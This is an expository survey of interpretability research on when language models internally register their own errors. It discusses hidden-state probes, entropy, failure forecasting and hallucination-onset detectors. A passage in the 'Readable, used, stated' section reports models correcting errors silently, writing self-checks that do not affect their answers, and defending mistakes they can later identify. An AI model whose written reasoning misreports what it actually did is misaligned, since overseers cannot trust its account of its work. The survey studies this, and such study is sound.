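# When during generation a language model registers that it has made an error

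## What it means for a model to register an error, and the moments at which it can

A language model is a large neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. That token is added to the text, which the model uses to compute the next probabilities. Some picks are errors, such as a wrong digit in a sum, a false name, or a step that does not follow from the one before. The model's internal activity often differs between right and wrong answers, and the difference can appear before the wrong token, at it, or some tokens after it.

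The signal could help prevent an error if it appears beforehand, but afterwards it can only prompt a repair. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from open-weight models, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect. These models are mostly smaller than frontier systems, and the numbers measured on them may not hold for the larger systems.

A model can "register" an error in three senses, none of which requires awareness: an outside observer can detect the error from the model's internal activity, the model's later computation uses information about the error, or the model writes that it has made an error.

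### One token at a time

A model is a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer computes a hidden state, which is a vector of thousands of numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at position t−1 to compute the probabilities for token t, and the sampler then picks token t from them. The model first processes the chosen token at position t, where it is already computing the probabilities for token t+1.

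The phrase "at the wrong token" can refer to two different states. The model computes the state before the token when the sampler has not yet picked one. The state after the token is the first computed with that token as input. If the sampler reran the same step and picked the right token, the state before the token would be identical in both runs, so a detector that uses this state can only predict the error. The exception is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the state before the token determines which token comes next.

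A model might write "17 × 24 = 398", when the product is 408. We assume for now that the model treats 398 as a single token.

| Where the state sits | Last token it has read | What it can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | the question's final token | how hard the question is, perhaps a rough plan |
| Just before the number | "=" | the probabilities of 408, 398 and the rest, but not the pick |
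| Just after the number | "398" | the pick, and how well it fits the earlier probabilities |
| End of the line | the line break | an evaluation of the finished equation |
| Later in the text | "Wait" | a doubt that is already in writing |

The last row hides the same ambiguity as the number itself. Whatever made "Wait" probable was present in the state before that word.

Studies differ in which of these places they read. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt to test whether a model already encodes that it may be about to state something false, and the last token of the answer to test whether the representation of the finished answer encodes the answer's faithfulness. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, read the model's state at "=" in three-digit additions. They could recover both the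 first digit the model was about to write and the first digit of the true sum from the late layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model, with about 90% accuracy.

The study used first digits because Gemma splits numbers into single digits. If the correct answer is 408 and the model writes 398, the error occurs at the "3", and the remaining digits only complete the wrong number. If the model had written 418, the error would have occurred at the second digit, so the state just before the number would have come one token earlier than the state just before the error.

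The commitment is the point at which the model emits the token, answer or action that makes the error, here 398. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, call the step that emits the answer the "commitment step". In models trained to follow instructions, this step is the first token of a short factual answer, but it comes later when the model answers in a full sentence. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the commitment is an action, and a tool call has not yet run when the model finishes writing it.

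### Sampling slips and wrong beliefs

The model can output 398 for two reasons. In a sampling slip, the state at "=" gave 408 a probability of 0.6 and 398 a probability of 0.25, but the sampler drew 398. In a wrong belief, 398 had the highest probability, say 0.9. "Belief" here means only which answer the model gave the most probability.

Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over all candidate tokens and measured in nats. In the case of the slip, if the remaining 0.15 is all on one other number, H is 0.94 nats. In the case of the wrong belief, if 408 has probability 0.06 and a third number has 0.04, H is 0.39 nats. A confident error has lower entropy than a hesitant right answer, so entropy alone is a poor error detector.

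What the next state can register depends on the surprise of the token just read, −ln p. For the slip, this is 1.39 nats, well above the average of 0.94 expected under the model's own probabilities. For the wrong belief, it is 0.11 nats, well below the expected 0.39. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B internally represents this surprise. Pushing the hidden states towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the model's next predictions, and pushing them the other way lowered it. So a slip leaves a trace that affects the model's later computation, but the trace marks only that the token was unexpected, and an unusual but correct word leaves one too.

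Later positions can also draw on what came before the error. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's response and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When the experimenters altered the activations from before the response to represent bread, the model accepted the word as intended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly. In the worked example, every later position can likewise draw on the earlier preference for 408.

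When the error comes from a wrong belief, there is no such mismatch to find. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that greedy decoding selects the answer with the highest probability, so a system with no other signal has no reason to doubt its answer. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions greedily, then showed the model its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones, and a second attempt raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Since no random draw was involved, the model must have used some evaluation partly separate from the original retrieval. They compare this to failing to recall a name but recognising that a suggested one is wrong.

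Errors in arithmetic may be harder for a model to register than errors in trivia. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge written sums such as "5 + 8 = 16". The check happens mostly in the middle layers and is a surface comparison of the numbers, while the models compute the actual result in higher layers. Information in these networks moves up through the layers and forward through the text, never back down. A middle layer reading "16" therefore cannot use the correct result, 13, if that result formed only in the higher layers at "=". Feeding the higher-layer activations back into lower layers made the models much better at catching the errors.

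The two kinds of error are harder to separate than the example suggests. In one case from Yeom and colleagues, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its probability was split over "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The model gave a wrong answer beginning with "Mos", the most probable single token at 0.312, although the right answer had more probability in total. Across nine instruction-tuned models, in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, some opening token of the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. That range probably overstates how often the model had the answer. In roughly four out of five of these cases, the first token matched the right answer but the later tokens did not, as when "Adam" leads to Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith, and the probability of "Adam" does not show which full name was more probable. The clearer cases, in which the first token came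 from a competing answer, made up 2.9% to 10.2% of wrong answers.

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common each kind of error is. It sampled 64 fresh continuations from every token position in a model's solutions to maths problems and counted how many reached the correct answer. It called a token a cliff if that share fell sharply from the previous token. In Llama-3.1-8B, 52.8% of cliffs were tokens other than the model's most probable one, which corresponds to a slip. In Qwen3-8B the figure was 17.7%. The smallest model in each family had a higher figure, 62.2% for Llama and 28.2% for Qwen. If the trend continues beyond eight billion parameters, which the paper did not test, the errors of large models will mostly be tokens the model rated most probable, and so will not register as surprising.

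A cliff, or sharp drop in the success rate, can occur at a token other than the wrong number. In one competition problem, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Neither token was the miscalculated value, 443. The rate climbed back to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait". Failure can therefore become likely at one token and something false can appear in the text at another, so a study has to choose which token to count from.

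### Reading a hidden state from outside

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on hidden states to read off a property such as "this answer is wrong". The usual form is logistic regression:

p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. Suppose a hidden state had just two entries, (2, −1), with weights (0.8, 0.5) and offset −0.3. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) gives an error probability of 0.69.

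A probe that is too flexible might solve the problem itself instead of reading the model's solution. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that the individual digits of the two numbers to be added were already readable at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct sum became readable only in much later layers. A probe that did its own addition should have produced the sum in earlier layers, so they concluded that the probes refine partial information about the result that the model has already computed.

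The standard measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random error above a random non-error. If a probe gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the wrong answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC does not determine where to set an alarm threshold, or how many alarms would be false when errors are rare.

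A high AUROC may also reflect cues visible in the text, so researchers compare the probe with a text baseline, a classifier given only the written words. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the first step of a maths solution to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. A classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.59, and the probe reached 0.787. However, word frequencies are a crude representation of mathematics, and the probe's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.63 to 0.84.

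*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a stricter test. It measures how much hidden states improve the AUROC of a baseline that combines the prompt, the output, repeated samples and the available token probabilities. If the baseline scores 0.80 and adding the hidden states raises it to 0.83, their contribution is 0.03, however well they score alone. Question difficulty is another possible explanation to rule out, since hard questions produce more errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that early in the reasoning, hidden states add little to a baseline that includes difficulty when the comparison is across different questions. They still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

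### Readable, used, stated

A successful probe shows only that the error can be read from the model's activations, and the model may not use that information. Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer in the prompt that asks the model to check it. The model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sensitivity scale where 0 means no discrimination. Restoring the original activations at the line break after the answer brought it back to 0.89. Restoring them one token later had no effect at any layer, so the model was not using the information at that position, at least for this task, although probes could read the verdict there as well.

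Probes can also detect an error when the text shows no doubt. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic chains. Probes detected them with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, yet none of the instruction-tuned models hedged in any of its 258 responses. This evidence calls for some caution because a planted number that the model would hardly have written resembles an extreme sampling slip. The probe may partly be detecting surprise, which would be absent if the error came from a wrong belief.

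A model's later computation can take account of an error that the text never mentions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes models that reached the correct answer after experimenters had inserted a wrong number at a critical step, sometimes without writing anything that identified the error. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats such silent corrections as a known failing of written reasoning. The evidence is weaker for errors that models make on their own. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched for silent corrections of these errors and found none, apart from cases where the model had probably seen the question in training.

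A model that does not mention an error while generating may still be able to identify it when asked. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, when asked about them separately, after defending them in the original answer. The model's answer when asked may not come from the same signal that it uses without mentioning the error. When Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the start of its answer, its reply depended on activity outside the surprise representation.

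Finally, a model can write that it is checking its work when the check has no effect on its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, altered the numbers in individual reasoning steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. Confidence hardly changed for over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a standard maths benchmark. Most such steps across the models were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification. In one example, the written check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the numbers altered earlier.

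## Before the error: forecasting failure from the question and the first steps

At the end of the question the model has written nothing yet, so a probe there can only forecast an error. Probes on the question, and on the first few tokens of the reasoning, predict failure better than chance. Researchers disagree about whether these probes detect a problem that this model tends to get wrong or a sign that something has gone wrong in this particular attempt.

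### Forecasts from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested such forecasts on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of a trivia question, had the model answer, and sorted the states by whether the answer was right. Their probe is simpler than a logistic regression. It averages the states that came before right answers (μ₁) and the states that came before wrong ones (μ₀), then scores a new state h by its position along the line between the two averages:

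score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, with w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ is the midpoint of the two averages, so a higher score predicts a right answer. On new trivia questions the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the wording of the question, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI model. On trivia, this classifier beat the probe for five of the six models and reached 0.85, so forecasting errors on familiar kinds of questions may not require access to the model. The hidden states were more useful when the subject changed. On questions about which country a city is in, the trivia probe scored 0.73 to 0.88 and the wording classifier 0.66 to 0.71. The trivia probe also worked on one-line sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but it scored only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

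The score behaves like a measure of confidence. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" tended to score lower than questions it tried and got wrong. The confidence can be misplaced. One of the highest scores among Mistral 7B's wrong answers came before it gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

Probes trained on maths problems can forecast a model's success at maths. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) reached an average AUROC of 0.84 across three maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, against 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. On coding problems the probes' advantage was small, and for one model the word-frequency classifier did slightly better. The forecasts also became weaker as the model reasoned more. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort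 to 0.64 at high effort, while the success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe misses. But with longer reasoning, more of the outcome also depends on steps the model has yet to take, which is a reason to expect weaker question-only forecasts for frontier models.

An older experiment looked for specific mistakes rather than overall risk. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on synthetic maths problems in which only some quantities matter for the answer. Before the first solution step, a probe could identify which quantities the model treated as necessary. On problems unlike those in training, the models sometimes calculated an unnecessary quantity, and in roughly 50% to 80% of these cases the probe had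 already marked it as necessary.

Those solutions were correct but longer than necessary. The wrong answers often arose because the model's state marked a quantity as ready to compute when its inputs were still missing. The researchers read this state at the end of each solution sentence, so the signal came shortly before the bad step, but not necessarily before the first step. The study is therefore better evidence that needless work can be forecast early than that wrong answers can.

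### A probe on the first step

Yuan and colleagues probed the solution itself. They had models solve competition problems in numbered steps, with greedy decoding, and trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of each complete solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They used 100 problems to train the probe and choose the best layer. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.953 on 200 other problems. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and right ones 4.87. Across nine models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the cross-validated AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98, with no steady trend by size.

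The first step is more interesting to examine than the end of a solution, where the error is already in the text. The first-step AUROC of 0.787 comes from only 89 solutions, so its confidence interval is wide. The paper describes this result as 98% of full-solution performance, but that compares it with the 0.800 that a full-solution probe reached on the small sample, not with 0.953. The first-step AUROC was lower, at 0.686, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

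The gap between the average error scores of wrong and right solutions changed differently in the two Qwen models that the researchers followed step by step. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was largest at the first step, at 0.41, a pattern the paper calls front-loaded. In Qwen2.5-7B, it grew from 0.11 at the start to 0.38. The gap would be expected to grow if mistakes enter the text one by one and later states reflect them. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) likewise found a usable signal in the last steps before the answer. The front-loaded pattern needs another explanation, and Yuan and colleagues take it as a sign that the model commits early to a flawed course.

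### Does the model know from step one that it will fail?

That conclusion depends on four premises. The probe's score must predict failure better than chance, reflect more than the problem's difficulty, and provide information that the written text does not. It must also be specific to the attempt, so that it would differ between failed and successful runs on the same problem.

The scores do beat chance. The interval in Yuan and colleagues' experiment stays above 0.5, and David (2025) found a stronger signal even earlier in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David had Qwen3-8B attempt 1,500 competition problems once each, half of them easy and half hard, and probed the last four tokens at several points in the reasoning. The AUROC was 0.84 after only four tokens, while a baseline combining token entropy and length reached at most 0.59.

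Difficulty could account for much of this. The sample has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, but difficulty still predicts the outcome. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so 73% of its right answers came from the easy group and 82% of its wrong answers from the hard group. A classifier given only the group label would have an AUROC equal to the average of these two shares, 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detects more than the group label. But each group covers two of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, so the probe could still be detecting differences in difficulty within each group.

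The token limit may also have helped the probe. David stopped each run at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 runs reached that limit. If a run without an answer counted as wrong, the probe was partly forecasting which problems need long solutions. A token limit can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 60.6% of a model's GSM8K answers counted as correct under a 224-token limit, while under a 448-token limit, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. Yuan and colleagues also used a 512-token limit for their step-by-step solutions.

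Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution will succeed. For each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, Bulut predicted success from the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem. This predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution's text. Published probes of hidden states score between 0.79 and 0.95.

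The looped-model study included difficulty directly in the baseline. Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of answers to logic questions, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. It scored 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. In a second test, on 1,164 questions that needed longer proofs, the baseline combined token probabilities with six facts about the question. It scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. The baseline had an unrealistic advantage because the six facts included which option was correct. The hidden states may add some information beyond difficulty, but much less than the first test suggested.

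How much of the same information the text reveals depends on the method used to read it. Yuan and colleagues treat the gap of 0.197 between their probe and their word-frequency classifier as evidence of concealment. But the classifier used only the words of the first step, while the hidden state at that point also reflected the question. Part of the gap may therefore come from information in the question. The paper also reports the probe's score of 0.787 once with 89 solutions and once with 200, so it is unclear whether the probe and the classifier were tested on the same sample.

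In the looped-model study, a stronger text classifier closes most of the gap with the probe. On the first set of logic questions, a word-frequency classifier given the question and the same 48 tokens scored 0.641. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.770, level with the probe. That result was fragile, because DeBERTa's score dropped to 0.523 when the study graded each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last. On the second set, which used the first conclusion throughout, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683. For finished answers, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes when applied to new material. A low score from a weak text classifier is therefore poor evidence that a model's hidden states contain information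 missing from its text.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

The premise about this attempt is the hardest to establish, and most studies cannot test it. Bulut shows why by splitting the AUROC into two parts:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers address the same problem. Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A probe that recognises only which problem is being attempted gives every answer to the same problem the same score, so its AUROC within problems is 0.5, but its overall AUROC is still 0.90. When the model attempts each problem only once, as in David's study, λ is zero and the result includes no comparison between attempts at the same problem.

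Yuan and colleagues ran a same-problem control. They sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and, where a problem had both right and wrong solutions, compared the probe's scores for the two. In four models, wrong solutions scored higher by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69. In the distilled reasoning model, right solutions scored higher, though only 14 problems were usable. But this control does not test the first-step result because, as Bulut points out, it used probes on full solutions, which can detect errors already in the text.

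Bulut ran the missing test, comparing solutions to the same problem, on public data with 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe built like David's reached 0.849 after four tokens when tested across problems, but it did no better than chance within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions. The looped-model study also compared answers to the same question, with mixed results.

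| Model and task | Tokens of reasoning read | AUROC within the same problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, competition maths | 4 | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic | 48 | 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.83 |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | 96 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 32 | 0.57 | 0.46 to 0.67 |

Only the second row is clearly above chance, and it rests on 73 pairs of answers from 43 questions. The probe's signal tracked when the answer appeared in the text. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually appeared earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer came earlier and 52% otherwise. A word-frequency classifier did as well as the probe on the 73 pairs, so the wording of the first 48 tokens differed between right and wrong answers.

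Bulut also trained separate probes for each problem and found some information about individual attempts, concentrated in three of the 22 problems, where the AUROC at four tokens was between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Early signs of a failing attempt therefore exist, but the best examples so far mostly reflect skipped reasoning, and none shows a model recognising a mistake it is about to make several steps later.

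These tests have limits too. Bulut fed the solutions back through a compressed copy of the model, whose most probable token matched the original text about 91% of the time. The models are also small, and a larger one might plan far enough ahead to reveal more about a particular attempt.

### Attempts to turn the signal into better answers

If a model's states can be used to predict an error, acting on that prediction should help. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

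The researchers first subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation. Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six points. Next they sampled up to twelve solutions per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With twelve solutions, this method chose a right answer on 62% of problems for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B model. Random choice gave 56% and 72%, and a majority vote gave 75% for both, although at least one of the twelve solutions was right on about nine problems in ten. Difficulty cannot help to choose between solutions to the same problem, so a probe that mainly detects difficulty should do about this badly.

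In the third experiment, having the models revise every solution lowered accuracy by three points. Having them revise only the wrong solutions raised it by one point, so this kind of retry would have gained almost nothing even if wrong solutions could be identified perfectly.

Finally, they took hidden states from a correct solution and blended them into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but this experiment is weak support. A hidden state also encodes the model's position in the text and what it has just written, so inserting one from another solution could ruin the output whether or not the model uses the error signal. One result suggests the opposite, since subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy on these problems from 33% to 47%. The 7B percentages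 are all consistent with a set of fifteen problems, which would make the gain two problems.

The looped-model study tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the hidden states, but none consistently improved the answers either. Its early probe helped a little when used to choose which of six partial solutions to continue after 80 tokens, with choices that beat 95% of random ones. The study did not establish whether this is better than finishing three or four solutions. These experiments rule out some easy uses of the signal, but they do not show that the models make no use of it.

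### A forecast of risk

When a model samples its tokens, a probe on an early state can at best predict the probability of failure. Just before the cliff token where Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34, a perfect forecaster would have put the risk of failure at 31%, even in the runs that went on to fail. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but that helps a probe only if the later mistake can already be read from the early state.

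The looped-model study trained another probe to predict, from the first 48 tokens, which of three options the model would choose on each logic question. Among 155 answers that turned out wrong, this probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's eventual answer only 17% of the time. The hidden states apparently contained information about the right answer, but the probe detected little sign of the particular error to come.

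A model may also have no internal representation of whether its answer is correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with the choice between refusing a question and making up an answer. The model makes that choice, so its hidden states must encode it. Correctness also depends on facts about the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer matches those facts. In the paper's tests, hidden states improved forecasts of correctness by at most about three percentage points over a baseline that included question difficulty.

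A probe may instead detect the model's own opinion of its answer, which usually agrees with the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated the two in models of up to 14 billion parameters by looking at cases where they conflict. Probes trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. If early probes work the same way, they will miss errors that come from confident wrong beliefs, such as the one about Milne's birth year.

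A forecast of failure can be useful before the model has made an error. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of several models should answer each question, and on one maths benchmark they matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

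## At the error: what the states around the wrong token show

Error forecasts made from the question or the first steps mostly reflect how risky the problem is. At the token where an error begins, the model's probabilities and hidden states contain more specific information, but some of it is gone a token later.

### The first wrong token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how easily a detector can tell each token of a hallucinated, or made-up, passage from ordinary text. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which human annotators marked the passages that contradict the source documents or have no basis in them. They recomputed the output probabilities at every position for four open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

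Entropy identified the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC close to 0.8. For the later tokens, no tested signal scored much above 0.5, which is chance level. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so the signals could barely distinguish most of a typical hallucination from ordinary text.

The later tokens of a wrong name are hard to detect as errors because they are likely given the first token. Suppose a summary names a city that its source never mentions. Many cities are possible, so entropy is high before the name begins. Once "Mos" is in the text, "cow" is almost certain to follow, whether or not Moscow is right. The entropy at a token is computed from the state before it, so the entropy at "Mos" would be the same if the sampler had picked a correct name instead.

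The figure of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy identifies errors, because Snel and Oh compared first hallucinated tokens with all correct tokens, many of which are routine words. Yeom and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones at the commitment step, using 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B. Entropy peaked at that step in both groups. It was higher on average for wrong answers, but the groups overlapped heavily. The probability of the emitted token separated them with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. So high entropy partly reflects that a name or number is about to begin.

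Other comparisons of right and wrong answers gave better results. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) used the lowest output score of any token in an answer to tell right trivia answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.79 for two models.

### How quickly an alarm can react

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats the start of a hallucination as a change point, an unknown moment when measurements shift from one pattern to another. As in industrial quality control, the aim is to sound an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it.

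The standard method, called CUSUM, keeps a running sum of the evidence:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)))

Here x_t is what the detector measures at token t, p₁ is the probability of that measurement in hallucinated text, and p₀ is its probability in correct text. The alarm sounds when the sum S reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the sum is 0 just before a hallucination begins. If the first four hallucinated tokens add 1.8, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the sum goes to 1.8, 1.6, 2.5 and 3.3, so the alarm sounds three tokens after the first wrong one. Because the sum never drops below zero, a long correct passage cannot push it far below the threshold and delay the alarm.

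A threshold of 1.5 would have caught this hallucination at its first token, but it would also have raised a false alarm at any correct word that contributed 1.8. This trade-off has a theoretical limit. If a detector may raise one false alarm per γ correct tokens on average, its delay is at least roughly ln γ / D, where D is the average evidence from one hallucinated token. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats on RAGTruth. With one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, the minimum delay is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

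The detectors that Itkin built were much slower at the same false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Non-linear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a running sum | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector also caught the fewest onsets, so the delays alone make it look better than it is. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Adding a running sum to the non-linear score shortened the delay by only 4.5 tokens, while replacing the linear score with the non-linear one shortened it by 12.9. The small gain from the running sum fits Snel and Oh's result, since a running sum helps little if the later tokens contain little evidence.

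These detectors used statistics of the text, a check for contradictions and the model's token probabilities, but no hidden states. Their measurements include the token just written, so the alarm always comes after it. After a delay of eleven tokens, a typical hallucinated passage is already complete.

False alarms are a bigger problem because errors are rare. Suppose one token in 1,000 begins an error, and the detector raises a false alarm at 1% of the others. Even if it catches every error, it produces about ten false alarms for each true one. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.8, and its scores for error onsets and for other tokens are normally distributed with equal variance, it catches only about 13% of onsets at that false-alarm rate, so it produces nearly 80 false alarms for each true one.

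Onsets were more common in RAGTruth, at about one per 230 correct tokens, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per token gives 2.3 false alarms per onset. Responses there have about 120 tokens, and if false alarms were independent, that rate would interrupt 70% of the fully correct responses at least once. A more accurate model would have more false alarms per onset, because it makes fewer errors.

### The right answer's probability at the commitment step

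Overall uncertainty does not show whether the model had the right answer available. Yeom and colleagues measured this directly by adding up the probabilities of every token that could begin the right answer:

P_mass = Σ P(v), summed over each such token v

For Saint Basil's Cathedral, the sum covers the probabilities of "Saint", "St" and "C" in the state before the token. The measure requires knowing the right answer, so it can help explain errors but cannot flag them when the answer is unknown.

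Between 16% and 47% of wrong answers had a P_mass of at least 0.2, and the share rose with model size. The researchers looked separately at the clearer cases, in which a competing answer supplied the first token. In Qwen3.5-9B, they compared 128 such failures with 840 right answers that also had a P_mass of at least 0.2. The right answer's most probable opening token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 when the model answered correctly.

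The paper takes this as a sign that models fail when the right answer's probability is spread over several tokens. But some of the gap follows from how the researchers chose the cases. Greedy decoding picks a wrong token only if it is more probable than every opening token of the right answer, so in a failure none of those opening tokens can have a probability above 0.5.

The probability of the wrong token is more informative. In these clearer failures, it rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models, which have not had instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.30 at every size. Larger instruction-tuned models therefore make this kind of error with more confidence, which should make it harder to detect from entropy. Snel and Oh saw no such decline in detection between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but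 they tested the older Llama 2 models.

The commitment step may also come slightly before the error. In the full-sentence answers, P_mass at that step averaged 0.92 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. When the right answer has a P_mass of 0.77, a competing token can have a probability of at most 0.23, so it can be the most likely token only if the 0.77 is split among several tokens, each with less than that. Many of the wrong answers therefore probably started with a token that fitted the right answer and went wrong at least one token later.

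Yeom and colleagues also tested whether a probe performs better on the state after the first token than on the state before it. In instruction-tuned models, probes on the state before the token reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.87. Using the state after the token added only 0.005 on average, compared with 0.030 in base models. The models decoded greedily, so a small gain is unsurprising.

### Uncertainty around a failing step

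In a long solution, the error can be a reasoning step rather than a wrong name. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (April 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied competition maths solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They split each solution at its blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger Google model, judge whether each segment was valid, with human checks. They defined a failure onset as an invalid segment that directly follows a valid one.

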